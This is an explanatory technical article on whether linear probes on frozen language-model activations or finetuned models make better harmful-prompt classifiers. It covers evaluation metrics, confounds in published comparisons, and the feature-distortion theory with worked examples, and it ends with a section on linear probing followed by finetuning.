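# When probes on frozen representations outperform finetuning for safety classification

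## What is being compared, and what counts as one method beating the other?

A safety classifier is a program that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that run large language models use such classifiers to screen users' prompts, the model's responses, or both. Developers often build the classifier from a language model, because a model trained on vast amounts of text already computes a detailed internal description of whatever it processes. They can leave the model unchanged and train a probe, which is a very small classifier, on the numbers the model computes internally. Or they can finetune the model, which means training its own weights further on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

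In principle, finetuning is the stronger method, because its best possible fit to the labelled examples is never worse than probing's. Both methods train a classifier f(x) = v · g(x), where g is the pretrained network (the backbone), which turns a text x into a vector of features, and v is the small final layer (the head), which turns the features into a verdict. Probing keeps g fixed and trains only v, while finetuning starts from the same g and trains both. Finetuning can therefore produce any classifier that probing can, by leaving g unchanged.

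Yet Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that finetuned networks can generalize worse than probed ones. Across ten image-recognition benchmarks, the finetuned networks were on average 2 percentage points more accurate on images like the training images, but 7 points less accurate on images unlike them. Many settings of the backbone can fit the same labelled examples, and those examples do not determine which setting will work on other data. Kumar and colleagues attributed the loss to feature distortion, in which finetuning changes features along directions present in the training data and leaves the others as they were. Whether probes have the same advantage in safety classification has to be tested, and many published comparisons cannot settle it because they change several things at once.

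### Activations, pooling and the probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it has one vector per token, called the token's activation or hidden state. This vector holds 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. If the model's weights stay fixed while a developer trains the classifier, the activations are a frozen representation. The same prompt then always gives the same vectors, so the developer can compute them once, store them and train as many probes on them as needed.

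A prompt of n tokens gives n activations h₁, …, hₙ at the chosen layer, but a simple classifier needs a single vector z. Pooling reduces the activations to that vector. Mean pooling takes the average, z = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n. Last-token pooling takes z = hₙ, because most language models process text from left to right, so only the final position can reflect the whole prompt. Attention pooling takes a weighted average with learned weights. A trained vector q gives token t the weight exp(q · hₜ), divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens, so a few informative tokens can dominate the result.

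The choice matters most when the harmful part of a prompt is short and the rest is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of cyberattack requests on prompts padded with whole code repositories, and a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the attacks. One remedy is to score tokens separately and take the maximum of a running average of the scores, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did for a detector of bioweapons requests in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They also tried a variant of last-token pooling that requires some extra computation. It appends a question about biological harm to the prompt and takes the activation at the end of the question.

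A linear probe is usually a logistic regression on the pooled vector:

p(harmful) = σ(w · z + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Training picks the weight vector w and the constant b that minimise the average cross-entropy over the labelled data, where each harmful example contributes −log p and each harmless one −log(1 − p). The loss usually includes a penalty on large weights. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a prompt lies. An MLP probe replaces w with a small neural network, though it need not be tiny. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained one with six layers and 12.6 million parameters on Llama-3.1-8B, where a linear probe would have 4,097.

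### What finetuning changes

Full finetuning updates every weight in the backbone and the head. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) finetuned two small text models from the Ettin family to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, adjusting 396 million weights in each. A linear probe on the same model's activations would have 1,025 weights.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies in between. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + s·BA, where s is a fixed scaling constant. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r small. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers, while full finetuning trains about a million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially computes exactly what the original did. Across the whole Ettin model, LoRA trained about 8 million weights,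 a fiftieth of the total. The original weights stay fixed, but training B and A changes the activations, so LoRA counts as finetuning here and its activations do not count as frozen.

The phrase "retraining the last layer" is ambiguous. For Kumar and colleagues, the last layer is the linear head, so training it alone is probing. The "1 retrained layer" in Cunningham and colleagues is the language model's last full layer, including all its internal weights, so retraining it is a light form of finetuning.

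Finetuned classifiers also differ in how they output a verdict. A guard model is a separate language model that developers finetune to label prompts or responses. Most of the well-known ones generate the word "safe" or "unsafe" as text, while others have a new classification head that outputs a score. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family released in both forms. The generative version writes a verdict and a harm category, and the streaming version has a head that scores each token as a response appears.

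Alderete and colleagues point out that with a new head, the backbone only has to make the two classes separable, whereas without one, training has to shift probability onto the verdict words in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In their experiments, the two forms differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the form of the output is probably a minor confound, at least for small models.

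A classifier with a linear head counts as a probe only if its backbone stays frozen. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) produces its verdict from a linear head on a small Qwen model, but training changed the backbone, so the guard counts as a finetuned model.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different source. Alderete and colleagues trained on Aegis 2.0, a collection of prompts with human safety labels, and used its held-out portion as the in-distribution test. Their OOD tests included machine-written jailbreaks (prompts disguised to get past a model's safety training), real user traffic, and harmless prompts that look harmful.

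Training and test data often overlap more than the dataset names suggest, so a classifier can do well on the shared items by memory. In Aegis 2.0 as released, 219 of the 1,964 test rows repeat a prompt from the training set, and 34 of those have a different label from the one in training. About a third of the prompts in a separate jailbreak collection also appear in the Aegis training data.

Holding out a type of attack is a weaker test if the training examples come from the same datasets as the held-out ones, because a classifier can pick up each dataset's typical wording and format. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) therefore uses leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), which trains a classifier on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

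### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers output a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items flagged at a given threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores above a randomly drawn harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

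AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no operator would use. Suppose two classifiers each score 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Classifier A scores 90 of the harmful prompts above every harmless one and the other 10 below every harmless one. Classifier B scores 10 of the harmless prompts above every harmful one and the other 90 below every harmful one. Both classifiers score the harmful prompt higher in 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful-harmless pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.90. But at a false positive rate of 1%, which here means one harmless prompt, A catches 90 harmful prompts and B catches none, because B scores ten harmless prompts above the first harmful one.

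| | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.90 | 90% | 90% |
| Classifier B | 0.90 | 0% | 100% |

Low false positive rates matter because harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a 1% false positive rate produces about ten false alarms for each harmful prompt.

Real detectors can also score well on AUROC and still miss most harmful prompts at a low false positive rate. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that a deployed safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. The ranking of methods can also depend on the metric, so a claim that one method beats another needs to name the metric. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar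 and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious damage. The probes beat a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on AUROC but had a lower true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

First, both classifiers should learn from the same examples, labelled under the same definition of harm. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) set a good example in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They trained simple text classifiers on exactly the same rows as their probes, so any difference could come only from the representation.

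The backbone should also have the same size and pretraining. Published comparisons of guard models seldom meet this condition. Alderete and colleagues found that earlier work tended to compare a new guard with others built on a different base model and different data, and in one case the architecture, scale, training data, finetuning method and form of output all differed.

Tuning effort is easier to overlook, and it can decide the result. At conventional learning rates (the learning rate is the size of each training step), Alderete and colleagues measured full finetuning 2.1 points ahead of LoRA on one of their two models. When they searched six learning rates for each method and compared the methods at their best rates, LoRA was 0.4 points ahead, which they counted as a tie. If only one of a probe and a finetuned model was properly tuned, a two-point gap between them could also disappear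 once both were. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that insufficient tuning is why their finetuned Gemma-3-12B generalised worse than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

Probes need tuning too, but they take so little compute to train that they can be tuned extensively. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. The choice of design mattered more than the choice of run, with typical test error falling from 0.064 for a mean-pooled linear probe to 0.025 for the best architecture. Beating a mean-pooled linear probe therefore doesn't show that a finetuned model beats probes in general.

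The comparison also depends on each classifier's threshold. Any detector catches more harm by flagging more, as Mishra and colleagues note, so they set each monitor's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts before counting what it caught. Comparing classifiers at their default thresholds can be very misleading. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen3Guard model on cases of regulatory violation, a task outside its training. At the default threshold, its F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of flagged items that are violations, was 0.158. Resetting only the threshold, using ten labelled pairs, raised the score to 0.804.

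### Three mismatches in published comparisons

Many studies compare a probe on a large model with a smaller finetuned model. McKenzie and colleagues took their main probes from Llama-3.3-70B and compared them with finetuned models of 12 billion parameters or fewer. Cunningham and colleagues report that a linear probe on their largest model performed about as well as a dedicated finetuned classifier 2% of that model's size. These comparisons are sensible for an operator who already runs the large model and can get its activations with almost no added computation, because they measure how much performance a given amount of extra computation provides. They don't show whether freezing a backbone is better than finetuning it, because the probe used a far larger backbone. The like-for-like comparison in Cunningham and colleagues' study is with the largest model finetuned in full, which did better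 than any of the probes.

The probe's training data can also tilt the comparison in its favour. Khatri and colleagues trained a probe on the training portion of Aegis 2.0 and scored it on the test portion. They compared its F1 of 83.5% with 81.9% for the guard model WildGuard and 77.3% for Llama Guard 3, figures taken from another paper. The probe had learned that dataset's labelling habits, while the guard models had learned their definitions of harm from other data. The probe's 1.6-point lead over WildGuard is therefore weak evidence for probing, since a guard model finetuned on the same training portion might have gained as much or more. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their results. Their activation-based detector beat Llama Guard 3 by 0.20 in AUROC after calibration on examples from the test domain, but they tell readers to rely instead on the comparison in which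 the detector had no such examples.

Finally, studies often compare probes with prompted models instead of finetuned ones. The probes of Kramár and colleagues performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at a tiny fraction of the cost, and beat the smaller Flash Lite, but all three Gemini models had been prompted to look for cyberattacks, not finetuned to do so. Prompted and finetuned models also make different errors. When Alderete and colleagues compared their finetuned 400-million-parameter models with a prompted model of eight billion parameters, most of the small models scored higher on Aegis 2.0, yet they flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, against 2–3% for the prompted model. A probe that matches a prompted model could therefore do much better than a finetuned model on such prompts but worse on familiar data.

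## Why can finetuning make good features worse?

Kumar and colleagues explained how finetuning can make good features worse using a two-layer linear network small enough to analyse by hand. The network computes f(x) = v · Bx, where the backbone B is a matrix that turns an input x of d numbers into k features, and the head v is a vector that combines those features into a prediction. The true labels have the same form, y = v⋆ · B⋆x, so a network with the ideal backbone B⋆ and ideal head v⋆ would be right on every input. Together, B⋆ and v⋆ are equivalent to a single vector, w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆. The labels are numbers and the training loss is the squared error, which makes the algebra easier than it would be for yes-or-no labels.

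The analysis assumes that pretraining went well, so that the starting backbone B₀ is close to B⋆. It also assumes that the training inputs span only a subspace S of m dimensions, where m is smaller than d − k. Every training input is then a weighted sum of the same m directions. Kumar and colleagues suggest typical sizes of d = 10,000 input dimensions, m = 5,000 training dimensions and k = 100 features. Test inputs from another source also vary in directions outside S.

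### Features change only in the directions of the training data

Let rᵢ = v · Bxᵢ − yᵢ be the error on training example i. The loss L is the sum of the rᵢ², and its gradient with respect to the backbone is

∇L = 2 Σᵢ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ.

Every term in the gradient ends in a training input. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input xᵢ, then xᵢᵀu = 0 and the gradient applied to u is zero, so finetuning never changes the features Bu. The output for u can still change, because it is v · Bu and finetuning changes v.

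Finetuning changes the features in S, the directions of the training data, because the gradient there is generally not zero, but it leaves the features outside S unchanged. This uneven change can do harm because both sets of features share one head. A proportional change to all features would be harmless. For example, if finetuning doubled every feature, halving the head's weights would give the same outputs as before.

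### The head and the features move together

Finetuning would still be safe if the head did all the adapting and B stayed where it was. The mathematics of gradient descent rules this out. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, the two layers change at the rates

dv/dt = −2 Σᵢ rᵢ Bxᵢ and dB/dt = −2 Σᵢ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ.

By the product rule, vvᵀ and BBᵀ then change at the same rate, −2 Σᵢ rᵢ (Bxᵢvᵀ + v xᵢᵀBᵀ). Their difference, vvᵀ − BBᵀ, therefore stays constant throughout training, which is called the balancedness invariant. If the head grows, the features must grow too, and by the first result they can grow only in the directions of the training data.

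*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) shows a similar balance between the layers of deep networks with homogeneous activations, where doubling the input doubles the output, as with the ReLU function max(0, z). The balance is exact only for gradient flow and approximate for the finite steps of real training. The paper leaves open what happens under optimisers that adapt the step size to each weight.

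### A worked example

In a simple example, each input is two numbers and the backbone has a single feature, so B = (b₁, b₂) and v is one number. The true weights are w⋆ = (1, 1), so the correct output is the sum of the two numbers. Pretraining has found the right feature, B₀ = (1, 1). The only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 1, and the test point is (0, 1), whose correct output is also 1.

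A probe keeps B₀ fixed, so fitting the training data requires v × 1 = 1, which gives v = 1. The resulting classifier is (1, 1), which is correct on every input, even though the second input was zero in every training example.

Finetuning minimises (vb₁ − 1)². The second weight, b₂, doesn't appear in the loss, so it stays at 1. Starting from v = 0 and b₁ = 1, the invariant reduces to v² − b₁² = −1, and training stops when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v ≈ 0.786 and b₁ ≈ 1.272. The output on the training point is then exactly right, but the output on the test point is v × b₂ ≈ 0.786. The feature has become 27% more sensitive to the first input than to the second, so no single v gives the right output on both.

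| | b₁ | v | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | | | 1 | 1 |
| Probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finetuning from v = 0 | 1.272 | 0.786 | 1 | 0.786 |
| Finetuning from v = 2 | 0.550 | 1.817 | 1 | 1.817 |
| Finetuning from v = −2 | −0.550 | −1.817 | 1 | −1.817 |

The result depends on where the head starts. If v starts at 2, the constant is 3, and v falls only to 1.817 before the training error reaches zero. Starting at v = −2 is worse, because v² = 3 + b₁² means that v cannot rise above −1.73 and so cannot change sign. The feature's first weight changes sign instead, which fits the training point but leaves the test output with the wrong sign.

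Stopping early doesn't help. From v = 0, both v and b₁ rise until their product is 1, at which point v is still below 1. From v = 2, both fall until their product is 1, and v is still above 1. The output on the test point always equals v, so it is never correct in either run, and stopping sooner would leave it further off. If v did rise from 0 to 1, the invariant would require b₁ = √2, and the output on the training point would be 1.41 instead of 1, so the network can't be correct on both points at once.

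### What the theorems prove

Theorem 3.3 turns this conflict into a lower limit on the OOD error of finetuning. Write L_ood for the average squared error on test inputs. At every moment of training,

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ].

The factor σ_min(Σ) is the average squared size of the test inputs along the direction in which they vary least. The theorem assumes that it is above zero, which means that the test inputs span the whole input space.

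The feature error ε is the distance between B₀ and B⋆ after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. The definition allows this rotation because rotating the features and the head together doesn't change the model's output. The theorem normalizes each backbone so that its rows are orthogonal and have length one.

The head alignment error φ measures how poorly the starting head v₀ aligns with the ideal head v⋆, with φ² = |(v₀ · v⋆)² − (v⋆ · v⋆)²|. It is zero if training starts from the ideal head, and ‖v⋆‖² if the head starts at zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that a random, normally distributed head also almost always has a substantial error, whatever its variance.

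The angle θ_max is the largest principal angle between R₀, the set of input directions that the pretrained features respond to, and S⊥, the set of directions orthogonal to the training data. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces. The cosine of θ_max is the smallest component that any unit vector in R₀ has in S⊥. In the example, R₀ is the diagonal line through (1, 1) and S⊥ is the vertical axis, so the angle is 45° and the cosine is 0.71. If the cosine were zero, some feature would respond only to directions in the training data, and the bound would guarantee nothing. For a subspace S chosen at random, this happens with probability zero.

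Scaling the example's feature to length one gives B₀ = (1, 1)/√2 and v⋆ = √2. If the head starts at zero and the test inputs vary equally in both directions, the bound on √L_ood is about 0.24, while the actual value at the end of finetuning is 0.375. The proof drops constant factors, so the bound is more useful as a guide to what affects the loss than as a number to calculate for a real model.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the finetuned network has very low error everywhere. Outside the training directions, its features are still those of B₀, which are nearly ideal, so its head must be close to v⋆. If the head started far from v⋆, it has moved a long way, and the invariant implies that the features in the training directions have changed too. A near-ideal head on altered features gives wrong outputs on the training data, which contradicts the assumption.

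Theorem 3.5 compares finetuning with probing. As B₀ approaches B⋆,

L_ood(probe) / min over t of L_ood(finetuned network at time t) → 0,

with convergence in probability. Even against finetuning stopped at its best moment, the probe's error becomes negligible as the features improve. The probe's error shrinks in line with the feature error, whereas finetuning's stays above a positive level. The theorem assumes more training dimensions than features (m > k), at least m examples spread over all of S, and non-zero cosines between the ideal features and both S and S⊥. The condition on S is there for the probe's sake, since a probe can learn how to weight a feature only if that feature varies in the training data.

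For normally distributed inputs and at least 5m examples, a further result, Theorem A.15, gives a threshold. The probe wins with probability at least 1 − δ if ε is below a constant times

cos θ_max(R⋆, S⊥) · cos² θ_max(R⋆, S) · δ² / (√k · log(n/δ)),

where R⋆ is the set of directions that the ideal features respond to and n is the number of examples. The tolerance for feature error falls as the number of features rises. The proof doesn't give the constant, so nobody can use the formula to check whether a particular model qualifies.

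On in-distribution data, the ranking reverses. By Proposition 3.6, L_id(finetuned) < L_id(probe) with probability 1 if the pretrained features are imperfect (no head on B₀ reproduces w⋆), finetuning converges to a local minimum, and the training subspace meets a mild condition on its angle to the features and w⋆. Every local minimum of a two-layer linear network is a global one, so finetuning fits the training data exactly. Since the training inputs span S, the finetuned network is then right on all of S. The probe has only k weights for m > k dimensions, so it cannot fit them all. This argument assumes error-free labels. Real safety labels contain errors, as the contradictory duplicates in Aegis 2.0 show, and a network that fits such labels exactly also fits the errors.

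### What remains unproved

None of these results gives an upper limit on finetuning's error when the features are imperfect. Theorem 3.3 subtracts the feature error from its lower bound on finetuning's error, so the bound weakens and then disappears as the features get worse. Kumar and colleagues had to subtract it because the errors from pretraining and finetuning might cancel out, although they consider this unlikely.

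A small extension of the example shows such a cancellation. Suppose each input has three numbers and the truth is (1, 1, 1). The training points are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with label 1, and the test point is (0, 0, 1). The pretrained feature is (1, b, 1), which is perfect if b = 1 and flawed otherwise. Finetuning starts from v = 0 and fits both training points exactly for every value of b.

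| b | Probe: largest training error | Probe: error on test point | Finetuning: error on test point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

With a slightly flawed feature (b = 0.9), finetuning does better on the training data and the probe does better on the test point, as in the theorems. At b = 0.5, finetuning does better on both. But at b = 1.5, where the feature is just as far from the truth, the probe again does better on the test point. Finetuning from zero leaves the head too small in this example, and a feature with b = 0.5 happens to increase it. So knowing that features are flawed isn't enough to tell which method will do better on new data.

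The theorems also cover only two-layer linear networks trained by gradient flow on squared error. Real backbones are deep and nonlinear. Classifiers also turn their outputs into yes-or-no decisions, so a positive squared error doesn't necessarily cause a wrong decision. With a threshold of 0.5, an output of 0.786 on the test point gives the same decision as an output of 1, while the output of −1.817 gives the opposite one.

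### Tests of the mechanism on real networks

The proofs cover only linear networks, so Kumar and colleagues tested whether deep image classifiers show the same effects. One prediction is that finetuning moves the features of in-distribution inputs further than those of OOD inputs. They tested this on Living-17, where a network sorts animals into 17 groups and the OOD images show different species, such as polar bears instead of black bears. Finetuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for OOD images.

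The difference is in the predicted direction and much larger than the measurement uncertainty of 0.0001, but it is small. The OOD features moved 89% as far as the in-distribution features, whereas in the linear model, part of each OOD input doesn't move at all. Distance is also an indirect measure, since it doesn't distinguish harmful movement from movement that a rescaled head could compensate for. Across five datasets and two ways of finetuning, the in-distribution features moved further in nine of ten cases. The exception was ordinary finetuning on FMoW, a satellite image dataset with training images from North America and test images from Africa and Europe.

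A second prediction is that finetuning is less accurate than probing on OOD data throughout training. To test this, Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on the OOD data to choose both methods' settings, including when to stop finetuning. With this unrealistic advantage, probing averaged 67.1% across ten datasets and finetuning 61.3%, so overfitting late in training doesn't explain the gap.

The gap varied widely around this average. The probe was ahead by 18 to 20 points on three of the datasets (DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A), and the differences on the other seven nearly cancel out. Finetuning was ahead on three of those seven. Two of them, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, are close copies of the training distribution, where the theory doesn't predict that finetuning will do worse. The third, FMoW, was the only clearly shifted dataset where finetuning came out ahead when stopped at the right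 time, with 40.2% to the probe's 37.1%. It was also the only dataset where the features didn't move in the predicted pattern, which suggests that the two results are connected. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the pretrained features for FMoW were not good.

The most direct test of the theory changes the quality of the pretrained features. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that the probe beat finetuning OOD with a MoCo-v2 network, but finetuning won, 71% to 66%, with a MoCo-v1 network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Finetuning also won, 92.3% to 82.7%, on CIFAR-10.1, a test set nearly identical in kind to the training set. The theory predicts both reversals, and a general claim that simpler classifiers generalise better would not explain them. However, the two MoCo networks may differ in more than feature quality.

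Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, also trained pretrained MoCo-v2 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL and CIFAR-10.1. Finetuning beat the probe on both, by 3.5 points on one and 7.7 on the other, although Kumar and colleagues had found that the probe did better on STL. Differences in tuning could explain the disagreement on STL.

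Trivedi and colleagues also measured how similar the features were before and after finetuning, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. The score was 0.68 on CIFAR-10, where finetuning did well, and 0.61 on DomainNet, where finetuning reached 45% OOD accuracy and the probe reached 80%. The features changed by similar amounts in both cases, so the amount of change alone is a poor predictor of how much finetuning hurts OOD accuracy.

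Trivedi and colleagues propose simplicity bias as a further cause. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the training labels, such as an image's background, and may ignore a more complex one that would also work on other data. On DomainNet, the finetuned model fitted the training data well but reached only 76% on new images of the same kind, compared with 89% for the probe. They take this as a sign that finetuning had learned shortcuts. Unlike feature distortion, which changes good features, simplicity bias affects which features training selects. It can also affect a probe, since the frozen features may already contain a shortcut.

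### How later theory changes the account

If finetuning lowered accuracy only by creating a mismatch between the head and the features, fitting a new head to the new data would restore it. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* tests this on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions.

In this 2024 paper, the researchers finetuned CLIP on ImageNet, saved copies of the network at intervals, and fitted a new head on each saved copy using data from the target domain. The accuracy of these new heads also fell as finetuning went on, so the features themselves had become less useful for that domain.

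The linear example behaves the same way if the new data include both directions. After finetuning from v = 0, the feature is (1.272, 1). The best single head for the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) together is v = 0.87, which gives outputs of 1.10 and 0.87. A new head repairs the damage completely only if the new data lie entirely outside the training directions.

In a deep network, few inputs are so unlike the training data that their features stay exactly the same. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, derived an approximate formula for nonlinear networks, including the Transformers used as language models. For small changes to the weights, the features φ(x) of any input x change by

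Δφ(x) = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

Here η is the learning rate, V₀ is the starting head, and δᵢ is the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities for training example i. The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, xᵢ), is a matrix that measures how much a weight update made for xᵢ changes the features of x. In a linear backbone it is proportional to xᵀxᵢ, which is zero for orthogonal inputs, so the formula reproduces the result of Kumar and colleagues. In a nonlinear network it is usually small but nonzero for dissimilar inputs. That would explain why the OOD features on Living-17 moved nearly as far as the in-distribution ones.

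In the formula, the size of the head also affects how much the features change. Feature changes are proportional to V₀, but their effect on the output is proportional to its square, because the head multiplies them again. With a larger head, a smaller change in the features therefore corrects a given output error.

The error from finetuning also depends on the scale of the features. In the two-input example with a head that starts at zero, the error on the test point is 0.375 if the feature vector has length one, 0.214 for B₀ = (1, 1), and only 0.00005 for B₀ = (10, 10). A small head on large features can fit the training point with hardly any change to the features, so finetuning ends up almost where the probe does. Theorem 3.3 still holds, but the error it guarantees is tiny. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026), a study of pretraining and probing in high dimensions, also notes that finetuning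 from a small head can leave the backbone nearly unchanged. It adds that larger changes can be useful because they may remove flaws from pretraining that a probe would keep.

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyzed how the scale of the initial weights affects finetuning in diagonal linear networks, where each input number has its own path through the two layers. They proved that finetuning finds the solution that fits the training data with the lowest total penalty, and that the penalty for using a feature can be smaller if pretraining already relied on it. The size of this reduction depends on the weights the network had before pretraining. If the earlier layers started with smaller weights than the later ones, finetuning can reuse the pretrained features and refine them at the same time. This works best when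 the new task needs only some of the features from pretraining. They also found that these starting scales affected generalization in image networks and in small Transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Two backbones with equally good features could therefore respond differently to the same finetuning.

So far, we have assumed that the features needed for the task already exist. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that has learned m features in pretraining and must learn one more from the finetuning data. In an experiment with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, full finetuning distorted the known features and generalized poorly, even though the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. The probe left the known features intact, but its error couldn't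 fall below a certain level because no head can make up for a missing feature.

The best results came from penalising changes to the backbone or from training the head much faster than the backbone. For an idealised version of the fast-head method, Boursier and Flammarion proved that the network learns the new feature while the old ones stay fixed, and that the number of examples it needs grows with d but not with m. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, orthogonal features and an input dimension that is large compared with m². Even so, it shows that a network can learn something new without distorting its old features, and that the distortion comes from updating all the layers at the same rate.

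There is also evidence that finetuning language models builds on what a probe can read. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports experiments that finetuned models on new relations constructed from ones they already knew. The new relations generalized better if a linear probe could read the answers to the original relation from the model before finetuning. This correlation remained after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts and how often their subjects appeared in pretraining text. The finetuned models' answers also followed the probe's predictions on individual subjects. If the same holds for harmfulness, the features that make a probe work well would also help finetuning, and the difference between the methods would depend on how well finetuning preserves those features.

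Some change to the pretrained features can be useful. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the features are near-perfect and asked how far they should move. They showed that the average gap between the labels and the network's predictions at the start of finetuning, which they call energy, sets an upper limit on this movement. A random head starts with large errors, so the features can move a long way, and early in training they move in inconsistent directions. If the head already fits the training data perfectly, there is almost no error left to change the features. Between these extremes, finetuning can stretch the features roughly along their existing directions, which separates overlapping classes without rearranging everything else.

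Ren and colleagues finetuned seven copies of a small network, starting from heads with different amounts of prior training. They then swapped heads and backbones among the copies to see how different the resulting features were. Backbones finetuned from an untrained or barely trained head worked badly with the other copies' heads, while those finetuned from well-trained heads were largely interchangeable. In a test on STL images, the most accurate network started from a head whose training had stopped before it fully fitted the data.

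## Does training the head first and then finetuning solve the problem?

Finetuning distorts good features when it starts from a head that fits the labels poorly. Linear probing followed by finetuning (LP-FT) tries to avoid this by training a probe on the frozen features first, then finetuning the whole network from there. Engineers already used LP-FT as a rule of thumb when Kumar and colleagues proposed it as a way to keep accuracy on OOD data. In their image experiments, it removed most of the trade-off between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. The gains on text are much smaller, and there seems to be no published test on harmful prompts or refusals.

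### The procedure

The version that Kumar and colleagues tested has four steps:

1. Run the training examples through the unchanged backbone and store the features that would enter the head.
2. Fit a logistic regression to the stored features, with a penalty on large weights. Try several penalty strengths and keep the one with the best accuracy on validation data from the training source.
3. Copy the fitted weights into the network as its head.
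4. Finetune the backbone and head together at several learning rates. Keep the learning rate and stopping point with the best validation accuracy.

Fitting the probe takes little compute, so LP-FT takes about as much as ordinary finetuning. The features can still change a lot if the learning rate in the finetuning step is too high. On two of their three datasets, Trivedi and colleagues got acceptable results only with very small learning rates, such as 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, and with the network's batch-normalisation layers frozen.

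### Why a trained head protects the features

Gradient descent changes the backbone in proportion to the errors on the training examples. If the pretrained features are perfect and all of them vary in the training data, the probe finds the ideal head, so every training error is zero and finetuning changes nothing. In Proposition 3.7, Kumar and colleagues state that, for the two-layer linear network, the OOD error throughout finetuning is zero when starting from the probe's head and above zero when starting from a random head.

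LP-FT is unnecessary in this case because the probe alone is perfect. For flawed features, Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on the error, because the path of finetuning usually has no exact formula. But the end point is easy to calculate in the three-input example from the previous section. The pretrained feature is (1, b, 1), the training points cover the first two inputs, and the test point is the third. LP-FT starts from the probe's solution, v = (1 + b)/(1 + b²), and v² − b₁² − b₂² stays constant until the network fits both training points.

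| b | Probe: error on test point | Finetuning from v = 0 | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

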